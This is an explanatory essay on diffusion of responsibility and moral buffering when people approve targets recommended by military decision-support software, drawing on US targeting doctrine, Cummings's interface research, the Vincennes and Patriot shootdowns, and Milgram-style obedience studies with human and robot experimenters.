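# Diffusion of responsibility and moral buffering when people follow targeting machines

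## How a machine's recommendation becomes a strike, and what "responsible" means

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less responsible for an outcome because others share the task. In military targeting, concern about this has grown with the use of decision-support systems, software that sorts data and recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, for a person to approve or reject. Usually several people are involved between the recommendation and the strike. Critics suspect that each of them may feel that the machine made the decision, or that a colleague has already checked it. The engineer Mary Cummings coined the term "moral buffer" for an interface or process that lets users distance themselves morally from the harm they cause.

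One such system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed before. That is more than one target every minute and a half. People may not have approved targets at that speed, since staff can approve a fixed site long before the fighting starts. How much thought they give each approval depends on the steps around it.

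### The path of one target

US doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases that can overlap and repeat. Staff officers were still learning these phases in a ten-day course in August 2026, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). None of the lesson titles in the syllabus mentions automation.

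The target in this example is a long shed behind a wall on the edge of a port town. An intelligence database lists it as a store for rockets. The shed and the people who handle the target are fictional, but the steps come from the doctrine, with Maven's screens added where CSIS describes them.

In phase one, the joint force commander, who leads the units of all the services in an operation, sets objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers which kinds of target matter most and who may validate them. If it ranks rocket stocks near the top, the shed becomes a more likely target before anyone has mentioned it.

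The second phase is target development and prioritization. Computer-vision software running on drone video detects trucks beside the shed and draws a yellow box around them on an analyst's screen. The analyst sees the box and its label on a map with other data, which came from 179 sources in the version of Maven that US Central Command used in 2024. The analyst can then confirm or reject the label. This check matters because the software can misidentify objects. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* cites US military tests in which, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts about 84 per cent, though CSIS describes large improvements since then.

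A targeting officer then opens an electronic target folder, a set of web pages with the intelligence, planning and legal information on one target. The software fills in much of the folder with text and images from shared databases, chiefly a national one that replicates across hundreds of nodes. The old entry "rocket store" therefore appears without anyone retyping it. The officer fills in the rest, and once the folder meets the required standard, the shed goes onto a list of candidate targets.

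Intelligence agencies may now vet the candidate, which means checking whether the folder describes it correctly. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. They also write that the agencies' answers are meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". They had evidently thought about diffusion of responsibility, though perhaps not by that name. Next, a board validates the target by confirming that the shed fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the shed goes on the joint target list.

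In phase three, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapon would destroy the shed and how many it would take. Software proposes which weapon to use on which target. Trained staff estimate collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and their property. The doctrine forbids basing the decision on that estimate alone, and if the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the defense secretary or the president.

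A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews both the choice of target and the forces that will attack it. The lawyer advises but does not authorize the strike, and the advice depends on the accuracy of the target folder. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, points out that a legal review based on an out-of-date classification would not have exposed the error.

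By phase four, the commander's decision and force assignment, the shed is one line in a long list. Staff have condensed the folder into a brief, used the brief to build a plan, and summarized the plan for the commander. The commander can reject the list or approve it, with or without changes, and one signature covers everything on it. Maven can also rank the aircraft or other assets that might carry out a strike. A user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack from the same screen.

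Phase five is mission planning and force execution. The crew receives an order with an aimpoint and a time, and the doctrine encourages staff to pass along the reasoning behind the target. Crews must identify what they are about to hit, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that for a planned target, the steps at this stage "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions". The crew are the last people who can stop the attack, and they must stop it if the target turns out not to be lawful, even though everyone else has already approved it. In phase six, combat assessment, analysts judge the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

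If the trucks had turned up without warning, the staff would have used dynamic targeting, which deals with targets inside the current planning period, usually 24 hours. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same standards apply, but the staff have less time and often less detail. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out most of the steps itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The people involved may then be just a strike cell, a small team that watches a target, decides on an attack and directs the weapon.

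### Recommending a target and attacking one

All of this assumes a system that only makes recommendations. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The technology can be simple, and some people count landmines. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems are used in several phases of targeting to flag information, forecast events or propose actions. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies the shed can kill people directly, but the same mistake by a decision-support system kills people only if somebody acts on it.

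The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also does not count a weapon fed by a decision-support system as autonomous when a human makes the decision. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) likewise holds that a system is "not autonomous per se" if it detects a target and presents it to an operator, who can engage or not.

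So the classification depends on the person, whose role can shrink considerably before the classification changes. After conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, the defence publisher Janes reported that parts of the software behind Maven can be automated to the point where a human approves a target and the system makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval over a phone or tablet link. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight.

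The Joint Chiefs raised a milder version of this concern in 2018. In an appendix on automation, which they class as "decision support technology", they warned against relying on it for targeting expertise. Their example is weather data passed from one computer to another. The person who receives the data at the end may not know how good they are or whether any forecaster has looked at them, and then takes a risk on a target using figures that may have expired.

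### Four things people call responsibility

If the shed turns out to be a furniture workshop, people who ask who was responsible may mean any of four things.

People may use "responsible" to mean that someone or something caused the outcome. The crew, the analyst, the targeting officer and the commander all did, as did whoever typed "rocket store" into the database years earlier. The software did too, because without the yellow box people might not have looked at the shed.

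They may mean felt responsibility, which is how far a person believes that they caused the outcome and must answer for it. This belief can be badly mistaken. A crew member who did everything correctly may be haunted by the strike on the workshop, while the person who made the database entry never hears of it.

Other people assign blame, and they tend to need someone they can identify. They can identify the crew and the commander but may not be able to identify the database clerk.

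The last meaning of "responsible" is answerable in law. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute" are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those determinations; the machine has no legal duties of its own. That wording covers planners as well as the person who fires. Just Security assigns the duty to verify a target to targeting officers, lawyers and the commander in the approval chain, and distinguishes three legal questions that people tend to confuse in public argument. An attack on a civilian object can violate the law of war even if everyone involved thought the object was military, although the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as sufficient. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake about the workshop would fall well short of one. Dereliction of duty, an offence in US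 military law, requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. A targeting officer who never checked the age of the database entry could be guilty of dereliction without having committed a war crime.

Accountability here means having to explain a decision to others and face consequences for it. How responsible someone feels does not determine whether they are held accountable. So when people in an experiment report feeling less responsible, that is evidence about their feelings, and a separate argument is needed to show that it matters for blame or law.

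### Diffusion, displacement and the two claims

Diffusion of responsibility requires other people to share the decision. The targeting officer is uneasy that the entry for the shed is nine years old, but passes the folder on because the validation board, the lawyer and the people estimating collateral damage will also see it. The officer still has a decision to make, but their share of it now seems small to them.

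Displacement of responsibility means treating an authority or a machine as the real author of one's own act. It can happen to someone working alone, such as an analyst who confirms a target the system has flagged and thinks, "The system found it, I only pressed the button." A crew member who thinks "The commander ordered it" is displacing responsibility onto a person instead of a machine.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for or considering contrary evidence. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias can help turn the human into a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends.

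Automation bias concerns what the analyst believes about the shed, while displacement concerns whose decision the analyst takes the strike to be. They are easy to confuse because both involve deferring to a machine, but either can occur without the other. An analyst might check every frame of the video and still feel that the system made the choice, while another might accept the label without checking it and feel entirely responsible when it proves wrong.

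Two claims follow about the people in the review chain, the sequence of people and offices that must approve a proposed target before anyone strikes it. The first is that an analyst who receives a machine's recommendation no longer feels that the decision is theirs. The analyst can still reject the label, but rejecting it no longer feels like one of two options to choose between. Evidence against this claim would be that people who followed a machine's advice felt as responsible as people who decided unaided. The second claim is that each reviewer relies on the others, so a chain of five people may contain far fewer than five real checks. Evidence against it would be that people examined a target's folder just as carefully when they knew others would examine it too.

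Better software may weaken one of the two claims while strengthening the other. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Members of a smaller team have fewer colleagues to share responsibility with, which should weaken the second claim, but each has far more machine output to defer to.

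## The moral buffer: how an interface can distance people from killing

Cummings flew F/A-18 fighters for the US Navy before she became an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the early 2000s she studied the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. Cummings (2004) describes a simulated workstation for that job, on which one person follows missiles and targets on a map and redirects the missiles as the fighting changes. In *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), she examined the ethics of weapons that need a human only when their goal changes. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) gives the fullest version of her argument and extends it to any decision-support system that can harm people, including hospital systems.

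The argument is roughly that an interface can weaken a controller's sense of responsibility for killing. The controller may be a thousand miles from the target and see only a symbol on a screen, so the killing has little emotional force. The controller also handles one small part of the mission and may not understand its overall purpose. The software does much of its work unprompted and explains little, so the controller starts to think of it as an agent with a will. The software is usually right, and in time the controller accepts it as a legitimate authority. When people die, the controller can feel that the computer made the decision.

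Cummings hedged nearly all of this, writing only that "the possibility exists" that an interface creates a moral buffer. She cited no experiment in which people acted on a weapon system's recommendation and then reported how responsible they felt. Her evidence came from military history, obedience experiments, airline cockpits and interviews with students, and the links between them were conjecture. Her firmest evidence was about how readily people accept a computer's answer. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants monitored gauges while doing a second task, and 39 out of 40 followed incorrect automated directives they could have checked. But this was automation bias, and the participants may have felt entirely responsible for their mistakes.

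In older systems, a commander decided to fire and a subordinate pushed the button, so the subordinate could at least claim to have followed orders. Cummings expected the controllers of newer weapons to be well-trained officers with the authority to refuse a launch, and she worried that a moral buffer would affect this group most. Unlike the subordinates, these officers have a real decision to make, which they could hand over to the computer.

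### Buffers and moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura uses the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off self-condemnation while doing harm. Cummings calls a buffer "related to but not the same as" this. Disengagement happens in someone's mind and needs no equipment, while a buffer is an artifact or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who did what. In her account, a buffer can be a conduit for disengagement.

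Of two officers using the same screen, one might therefore think that the software chose the target, while the other feels guilty about the choice. The distinction between the buffer and its effect is useful to designers, who can change the screen but cannot control what an officer thinks. It also makes the theory hard to refute. If an officer feels fully responsible despite the interface, Cummings could say either that there was no buffer or that it had no effect on this officer, and she gives no test for telling these apart.

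Cummings also uses the term loosely. In the 2006 paper, she counts even a euphemism, the military phrase "distant punishment", as a form of moral buffering. Cummings (2010) applies the term more narrowly to people's greater readiness to use deadly force at a distance, which doesn't depend on who seems to have made the decision.

### Does distance make killing easier?

Cummings relies on Dave Grossman, a psychologist and former US Army officer who wrote *On Killing* (1995), for the effect of distance. Grossman argues that people strongly resist killing at close quarters and that this resistance falls as the target gets farther away, from near its highest in hand-to-hand combat to its lowest among bomber crews and artillery. Cummings reports his claim that soldiers in hand-to-hand combat have often refused to kill, while people firing from far away almost never have. Grossman adds that emotional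 distance has a similar effect, and that it can come from racial or cultural contempt, a sense of moral superiority, or equipment such as video screens and thermal sights, whose use he calls "Nintendo warfare". Cummings thought interface designers should be most concerned about the equipment.

The curve's axes run only from "close" to "far" and from "low" to "high", so it does not plot measurements, although it looks like data. Fear could also explain the pattern. Sharkey (2012) accepts that distance makes killing easier, and points out that distance removes two obstacles, the resistance to killing and the fear of being killed. A soldier who does not fire at close range may be trying to avoid being shot.

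Historians have also challenged the evidence behind Grossman's thesis. He drew heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that no more than about a quarter of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a given action. Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the data for this claim. The Canadian historian Robert Engen later examined wartime questionnaires from Canadian infantry officers and found little sign of men unwilling to shoot. These criticisms weaken the claim that people have a strong natural resistance to killing at close range, and if that resistance is small, distance cannot reduce it much.

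Cummings's other evidence about distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person, the "learner", what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. She writes that 70 per cent refused when the learner was "in sight", against 35 per cent when the learner was "completely out of contact". Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, list the results for each version of the experiment. Four versions varied how close the learner was, with 40 participants in each:

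| Where the learner was | Refused to go to the maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 14 | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 15 | 37.5% |
| Same room | 24 | 60% |
| Same room, participant holding the learner's hand on the shock plate | 28 | 70% |

So the 70 per cent figure is for people who had to use physical force, and the figure for those who only had the learner in the room is 60. The remote learner was not completely silent either, since he pounded on the wall after the 300-volt shock, according to *Obedience to Authority*, from the textbook publisher W. W. Norton. In a pilot study with no sound from the learner, every participant went to the maximum shock, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*. Cummings's general point still holds despite her error, because the difference between 35 per cent with a remote learner and 60 per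 cent with the learner in the room is large, and it might have been larger if the remote learner had been silent.

The small gap between the first two rows should trouble an interface designer. Participants in the second version could hear the learner's cries, and only one more of them refused. Sharing a room with the learner seems to have mattered more than knowing about his pain. The groups were small, though, and the versions may have differed in more than distance. The psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb designed a newer experiment partly to settle that question, randomly assigning 160 people to four conditions. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* reports that people obeyed more when the experimenter was near. A missile controller may be a thousand miles from the target and a few feet from a commander, so both distances could make obedience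 more likely.

### When the computer seems to act by itself

Cummings's argument also depends on people seeing the computer as an agent, since distance alone would not lead them to think it had made the decision. She argues that they see it this way most readily when a system has a lot of authority and gives its users little feedback. Her example is airline pilots, who ask about their flight-management software, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" These questions are weak evidence, because people talk this way about cars and printers without holding them morally responsible, and a pilot who asks why the software did something is at least still paying attention.

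She also cites *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), which examined whether people who blame a computer mean it literally. Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates at a Californian university. Of these, 79 per cent thought that computers could make decisions, 45 per cent thought that they could have intentions, and 83 per cent thought that at least one of the two was possible. The students then judged two stories of computer error, one in which a cancer patient received too much radiation and one in which a qualified job applicant was turned down.

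Only about a fifth consistently blamed the computer. Cummings summarizes this as showing that educated people "do hold computers at least partially responsible", which is true of some of them but leaves out the majority. The students' reasons weaken the finding further. Their reasons for blaming people were mostly failures to meet a reasonable standard, for example through negligence, whereas 96 per cent of their reasons for blaming the computer were that it had played a part in the events that led to the harm. This is causal responsibility, and someone can believe that a computer helped cause a death without excusing the person who used it.

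Friedman and Millett also varied how much humans were involved in the radiation story. The machine ran on its own in one version, a hospital orderly operated it in another, and the attending physician oversaw it in a third. Blame for the computer did not differ significantly between the versions, but at most six students blamed it, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. More importantly, the students were judging other people's conduct in hypothetical cases. Cummings needed to know what people think about their own decisions, and someone who would never accept "the computer did it" from a doctor might still find that excuse comforting after their own mistake.

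There is even less evidence that compartmentalised work creates a moral buffer. Cummings takes from Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn the hypothesis that people confined to one part of an automated system lose sight of its purpose, and then blame the computer when something goes wrong. She offers no case in which this happened, though it plausibly describes an analyst who spends a shift confirming yellow boxes and never hears what happened to any of them.

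### APACHE and the cartoon dog

A medical example best explains how advice could turn into authority. Hospitals use APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) to estimate when further treatment of a very sick patient would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings describes how, after years of accurate predictions, overworked staff could come to rely on the tool, treating its output first as a rule of thumb and then as the default. The hospital would then have, in effect, a closed-loop system, in which the computer's output leads to action without anyone really deciding, even though no one has changed the rules and a doctor still gives the order.

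A doctor using APACHE could claim that the computer, not the doctor, had decided to turn off a patient's life support. APACHE is a real product, but the excuse is Cummings's hypothetical, and she does not report that any doctor used it. It is still her most useful example for targeting, because a tool's accuracy can lead people to trust it too much. She notes that people generally regarded APACHE as highly predictive for groups of patients, not for individuals. A doctor who treats it as an authority on one patient is trusting it on a question it was not built to answer, and a targeting officer might do the same with software that has a good average record but a wrong entry for one building.

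Cummings described a cartoon dog that served as the help feature in a real cruise-missile planning program, which the military had built on Microsoft Excel. She found it "curious" that the designers had put such a cheerful animal in front of a mid-career officer planning an attack, and argued that it could make killing feel more remote. She considered the defence that a friendly interface might relieve a planner's stress, but replied that making the task more "fun" was the wrong way to do that.

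The programmers may simply have left the dog in, since Excel came with animated helpers in those years and one of them was a dog. It could still have done harm, because a buffer in Cummings's sense can be unintentional. But she did not compare planners who had the dog with planners who did not, and it probably mattered little compared with the distance, the deadlines and the orders. The rest of the program is a more serious concern, because it presented an attack as a spreadsheet.

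### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

Two of Cummings's examples involve actual deaths. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out in their heads from readings taken at different times.

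The official inquiry partly supports her view. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and collected accurate data, but he recommended better displays, including one that might show whether a contact was climbing or descending. He doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because the captain had less than five minutes to decide and many other reasons to suspect an attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another source of confusion. The captain asked about the contact by its track number, which the computer had by then reassigned to a US Navy jet that was descending.

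On either account, the crew had a false belief about an aircraft, but neither suggests that they felt the decision belonged to the computer. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the captain gave the order to fire. The Navy disciplined no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but that doesn't show what the crew felt.

A better illustration of the buffer, which Cummings does not mention, comes from a nearby ship, the Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the contact climbing steadily and correctly concluded that it was a civilian airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass his conclusion on because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than he had. We can't tell from this account whether he felt less responsible or only less sure.

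The Patriot cases come closer to Cummings's argument. Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Both shootdowns happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although Cummings dates them to 2004. On 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. In the other case, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, the type of aircraft Cummings had flown.

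The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the first one happened. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The software's classification criteria were very broad, and the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed. The crew also had a poor view of the wider airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, whereas Cummings says Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system, but if they had waited, it would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

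*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces that trust much further back. Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, had helped assess the shootdowns at the request of a general alarmed by the operators' "absolute trust in automation". The shootdowns were two of only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the operators' training had not covered this. The Patriot community prized "trusting the system without question", drilled its crews in routines, and put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had in a sense done what the Army taught them.

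This is good evidence for one of Cummings's steps, the acceptance of a computer as a legitimate authority, but it corrects her account of how that happens. In the APACHE example, users gradually come to defer to the tool because it keeps being right, whereas the Army taught operators to defer to a tool that its own tests had shown to be fallible. However, Hawley diagnosed automation bias and did not report how responsible the operators felt. Distance explains little here, because the crews of the Vincennes and of the battery that shot down the Tornado thought they were about to be hit, and people who believe they are firing in self-defence do not need a buffer to justify it.

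### Drone video

One objection to Cummings is that a drone's camera shows the victim up close. A Second World War bomber crew might see a burning city from several miles up. A drone crew may watch one man for days, see him with his family, and then see what the missile does to him. Some crews have reported lasting distress. Cummings (2010) accepted part of this objection. She still feared that drones would lead to more killing with less reflection, because they had cut the time needed to find a suspect and authorize an attack from days or weeks to minutes or hours. But she also thought that live video could make attacks "safer, more ethical", since lawyers, politicians and commanders could watch the same pictures and agree on what to do.

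This is a sound objection to measuring the buffer in miles. Grossman's curve puts long-range weapons at the bottom regardless of what the crew can see. He also counted video screens as a source of distance, which is hard to reconcile with a picture clear enough to show a victim's family. Any defensible version of the claim has to be about what a person sees and understands.

It weakens the rest of the argument less. Distress does not show that someone hesitated or felt free to refuse. Milgram (1963) reports that participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, yet 26 of the 40 still gave the highest shock. Also, only some of the people involved see the video. In the case of the shed, an analyst saw trucks in a yellow box, a targeting officer read a folder, and the commander approved a line in a list. The crew may have had the best view of the people inside, but the others had already chosen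 the target. Even from a perfect picture, an analyst could not tell whose decision the strike was.

It is also unclear whether a larger audience helps. In 2006 Cummings advised designers to involve as few people as possible, arguing that people put in less effort in groups, and suggested that the computer might count as another member of the group. A dozen officials watching the same video might catch a mistake that a lone crew would miss. But each might also, like Carlson, notice something odd and assume that someone with a better screen had already dealt with it.

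## Obedience to robots and computers in Milgram-style experiments

Cummings assumed that a computer could become an authority like those Milgram studied, whose instructions people follow even when troubled by them. Milgram's authorities were all human, but researchers have since repeated parts of his work with robots in charge. Participants complied, though usually less than they did with a person. How far these results apply to an officer reading a recommendation on a screen depends partly on why Milgram's participants complied, which psychologists still dispute.

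### Milgram's procedure and its variations

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram recruited members of the public for what they thought was a study of learning. Each volunteer met a man who was Milgram's accomplice, and a rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and punished each mistake by pressing a switch on a shock generator. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to go one switch higher each time. The shocks were fake, but in the standard version the teacher heard the learner cry out through the wall.

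If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted prods to use in order. The first was "Please continue" and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Milgram counted people as obedient only if they went to 450 volts, and in the standard version 62.5 per cent did.

That is one of the higher figures from Milgram's 23 versions. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in these 21 versions, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to the maximum. The rate in a single version ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40.

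Haslam and colleagues then looked for features of the experiment that independently predicted obedience, and found eight. Distance from the learner and distance from the experimenter both mattered. Only 3 of 20 people obeyed when the learner was a friend or relative, 4 of 20 when two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, and 4 of 40 when two other teachers, both accomplices, refused to continue. Oddly, people obeyed somewhat more when a fellow participant was in charge instead of a scientist, but Haslam and colleagues suspect this result is unreliable.

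Direct orders had the largest effect. When the experimenter let teachers choose the level of each shock, 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. In another version, two accomplices posing as fellow teachers proposed a stronger shock every time, but the participant could veto any increase because the lowest of the three teachers' proposals applied. Only 7 of 40 participants let the shocks reach the maximum. This version is the closest Milgram came to testing a decision-support system, since others recommended an action and a person could reject it. Most participants did reject it at some point, but the advice came from two strangers with no special knowledge, and people might defer more to software that has usually been right.

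Obedience was highest when participants read out the words while an accomplice gave the shocks, with 37 of 40 continuing to the end. A targeting officer who passes a folder along is in a similar position, contributing to a strike that someone else carries out. The result comes from only one version of the experiment, and seeing a peer obey may also have encouraged the participants. But in a version where participants gave the shocks themselves while accomplices urged them to obey, 29 of 40 went to the maximum, so encouragement probably isn't the whole explanation.

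All of these figures are less reliable than they look. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, and many participants seem to have doubted the set-up.

### Why people continued

In 1974, Milgram settled on the explanation that people under authority can enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of another person's will. Giving the shocks may upset them badly, but they feel that the experimenter is responsible. This is displacement of responsibility. If a machine could put people in the same state, Cummings's argument would be much stronger.

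Milgram's data fit this explanation poorly. He asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves, as Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) acknowledge in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They defend the agentic state, replying that participants gave these answers after the event and may have felt differently while at the shock generator. That's possible, but then it is hard to see how any later account of feeling responsible could count against the theory.

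Critics also argue that participants who felt like mere instruments should have responded best to a direct order. The experimenter's first three prods were requests or suggestions, and they generally worked. The fourth was the only direct order, and people who heard it refused. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from a professor can function as an order, and that the fourth prod contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked.

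The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who pooled Milgram's data) developed the main rival explanation, engaged followership. On this view, people continue because they identify with science and think the experimenter's cause justifies what they are doing. An officer who approved a doubtful target for similar reasons might feel fully responsible for the decision and proud of it.

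In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco, Slater, Reicher, Alexander Haslam and colleagues tested the idea of the agentic state with a computer-generated learner. Forty male students in London read out four possible answers to each question, one of them correct, and gave the learner a virtual shock when he chose wrongly. They tended to say the correct answer louder than the wrong ones, apparently to help him, and did so more than 20 control participants who read the same words with no learner present. Even so, 34 of the 40 continued to the end.

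Milgram's explanation held that participants lost sight of the victim, and the team concluded that it was wrong. That conclusion goes too far, because a person can notice someone's suffering, try to reduce it and still hold the experimenter responsible for it. Someone who wants the shocks to stop but doesn't feel free to stop them might hint at the right answer.

People can also use the agentic state as an excuse. *Shock Treatment*, a restaging of Milgram's work, opens with an account by Tony Lagouranis, a former interrogator. His therapist cited the experiments to relieve his guilt, but he objected that she "made it sound like they didn't have a choice", which he knew was wrong.

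Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, presented the experiment to some participants as science and to others as marketing, and found no significant difference in obedience. This is a problem for engaged followership, because few people can identify with marketing research as strongly as with science. A simpler possibility is that participants dreaded confronting the experimenter. Grzyb and Doliński cite an analysis in which an average of about 11 per cent went to the maximum in versions where they could stop without a direct clash, against about 55 per cent where they could not. The effect of confrontation probably overlaps with that of direct orders, so I can't easily say which of the two matters. Either would make Milgram's results harder to apply to software, because an analyst can reject a target it suggests without confronting anyone.

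Grzyb and Dolinski also ran a new experiment to try to make participants feel more responsible. They reasoned that real teachers feel partly to blame for their pupils' mistakes, whereas Milgram's "teachers" were only examiners. Half of the 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him, and the other half only tested him. The experiment ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts, to limit the stress on participants. Among those who only tested the learner, 90 per cent reached the last switch, compared with 77.5 per cent of those who had taught him. The difference is five people and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Those who had taught the learner needed significantly more prods from the experimenter.

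This is weak support for the agentic state. The researchers did not ask anyone how responsible they felt, and people who had taught the learner may have liked him more. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that spending time with the learner did not reduce obedience in earlier studies, but participants in those studies spent that time filling in questionnaires in the same room, which is not much like working together on a task.

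### Robots in the experimenter's role

The first robot experiments used a tedious task instead of electric shocks. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had participants rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. The experimenter was either a man in a lab coat or Nao, a small humanoid robot that sat on a desk and was called Jim. UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014), from the team's university, describes Nao as unthreatening. Participants believed that artificial intelligence ran the robot, but a person in the next room controlled it. When participants tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue. The session ended once they had worked for 80 minutes or objected five times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers had told them twice that they could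 quit.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, used a similar file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. Pepper or a human experimenter spoke up if a participant showed reluctance, for example by pausing for more than ten seconds.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a professor or a humanoid robot told participants to give electric shocks to a learner in the next room. The procedure again stopped at the tenth switch. Each group had 20 people.

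The closest of these studies to military work is *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), which the US Air Force funded. Participants searched blurry radar images for four types of hostile vehicle among similar decoys, while a coach told them how many they had found. They were to practise until they felt ready for a test. When they asked to move on, the coach told them to keep practising, up to four times, in words adapted from Milgram's prods. The researchers measured how long participants continued between their first request and their fifth. The coach was a person, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. The paper's first experiment had 60 civilians, and its second had 91 US Air Force Academy cadets, some of whom were coached by Baxter, a robot about six feet tall.

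| Experiment | What counted as compliance | With a robot | With a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files for 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Continuing to rename files | 63% | 75% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving all ten shocks | 90% | 90% |
| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, civilians | Extra time spent practising | About 10 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
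| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, cadets | Extra time spent practising | About 8 to 11 minutes | 27.6 minutes |

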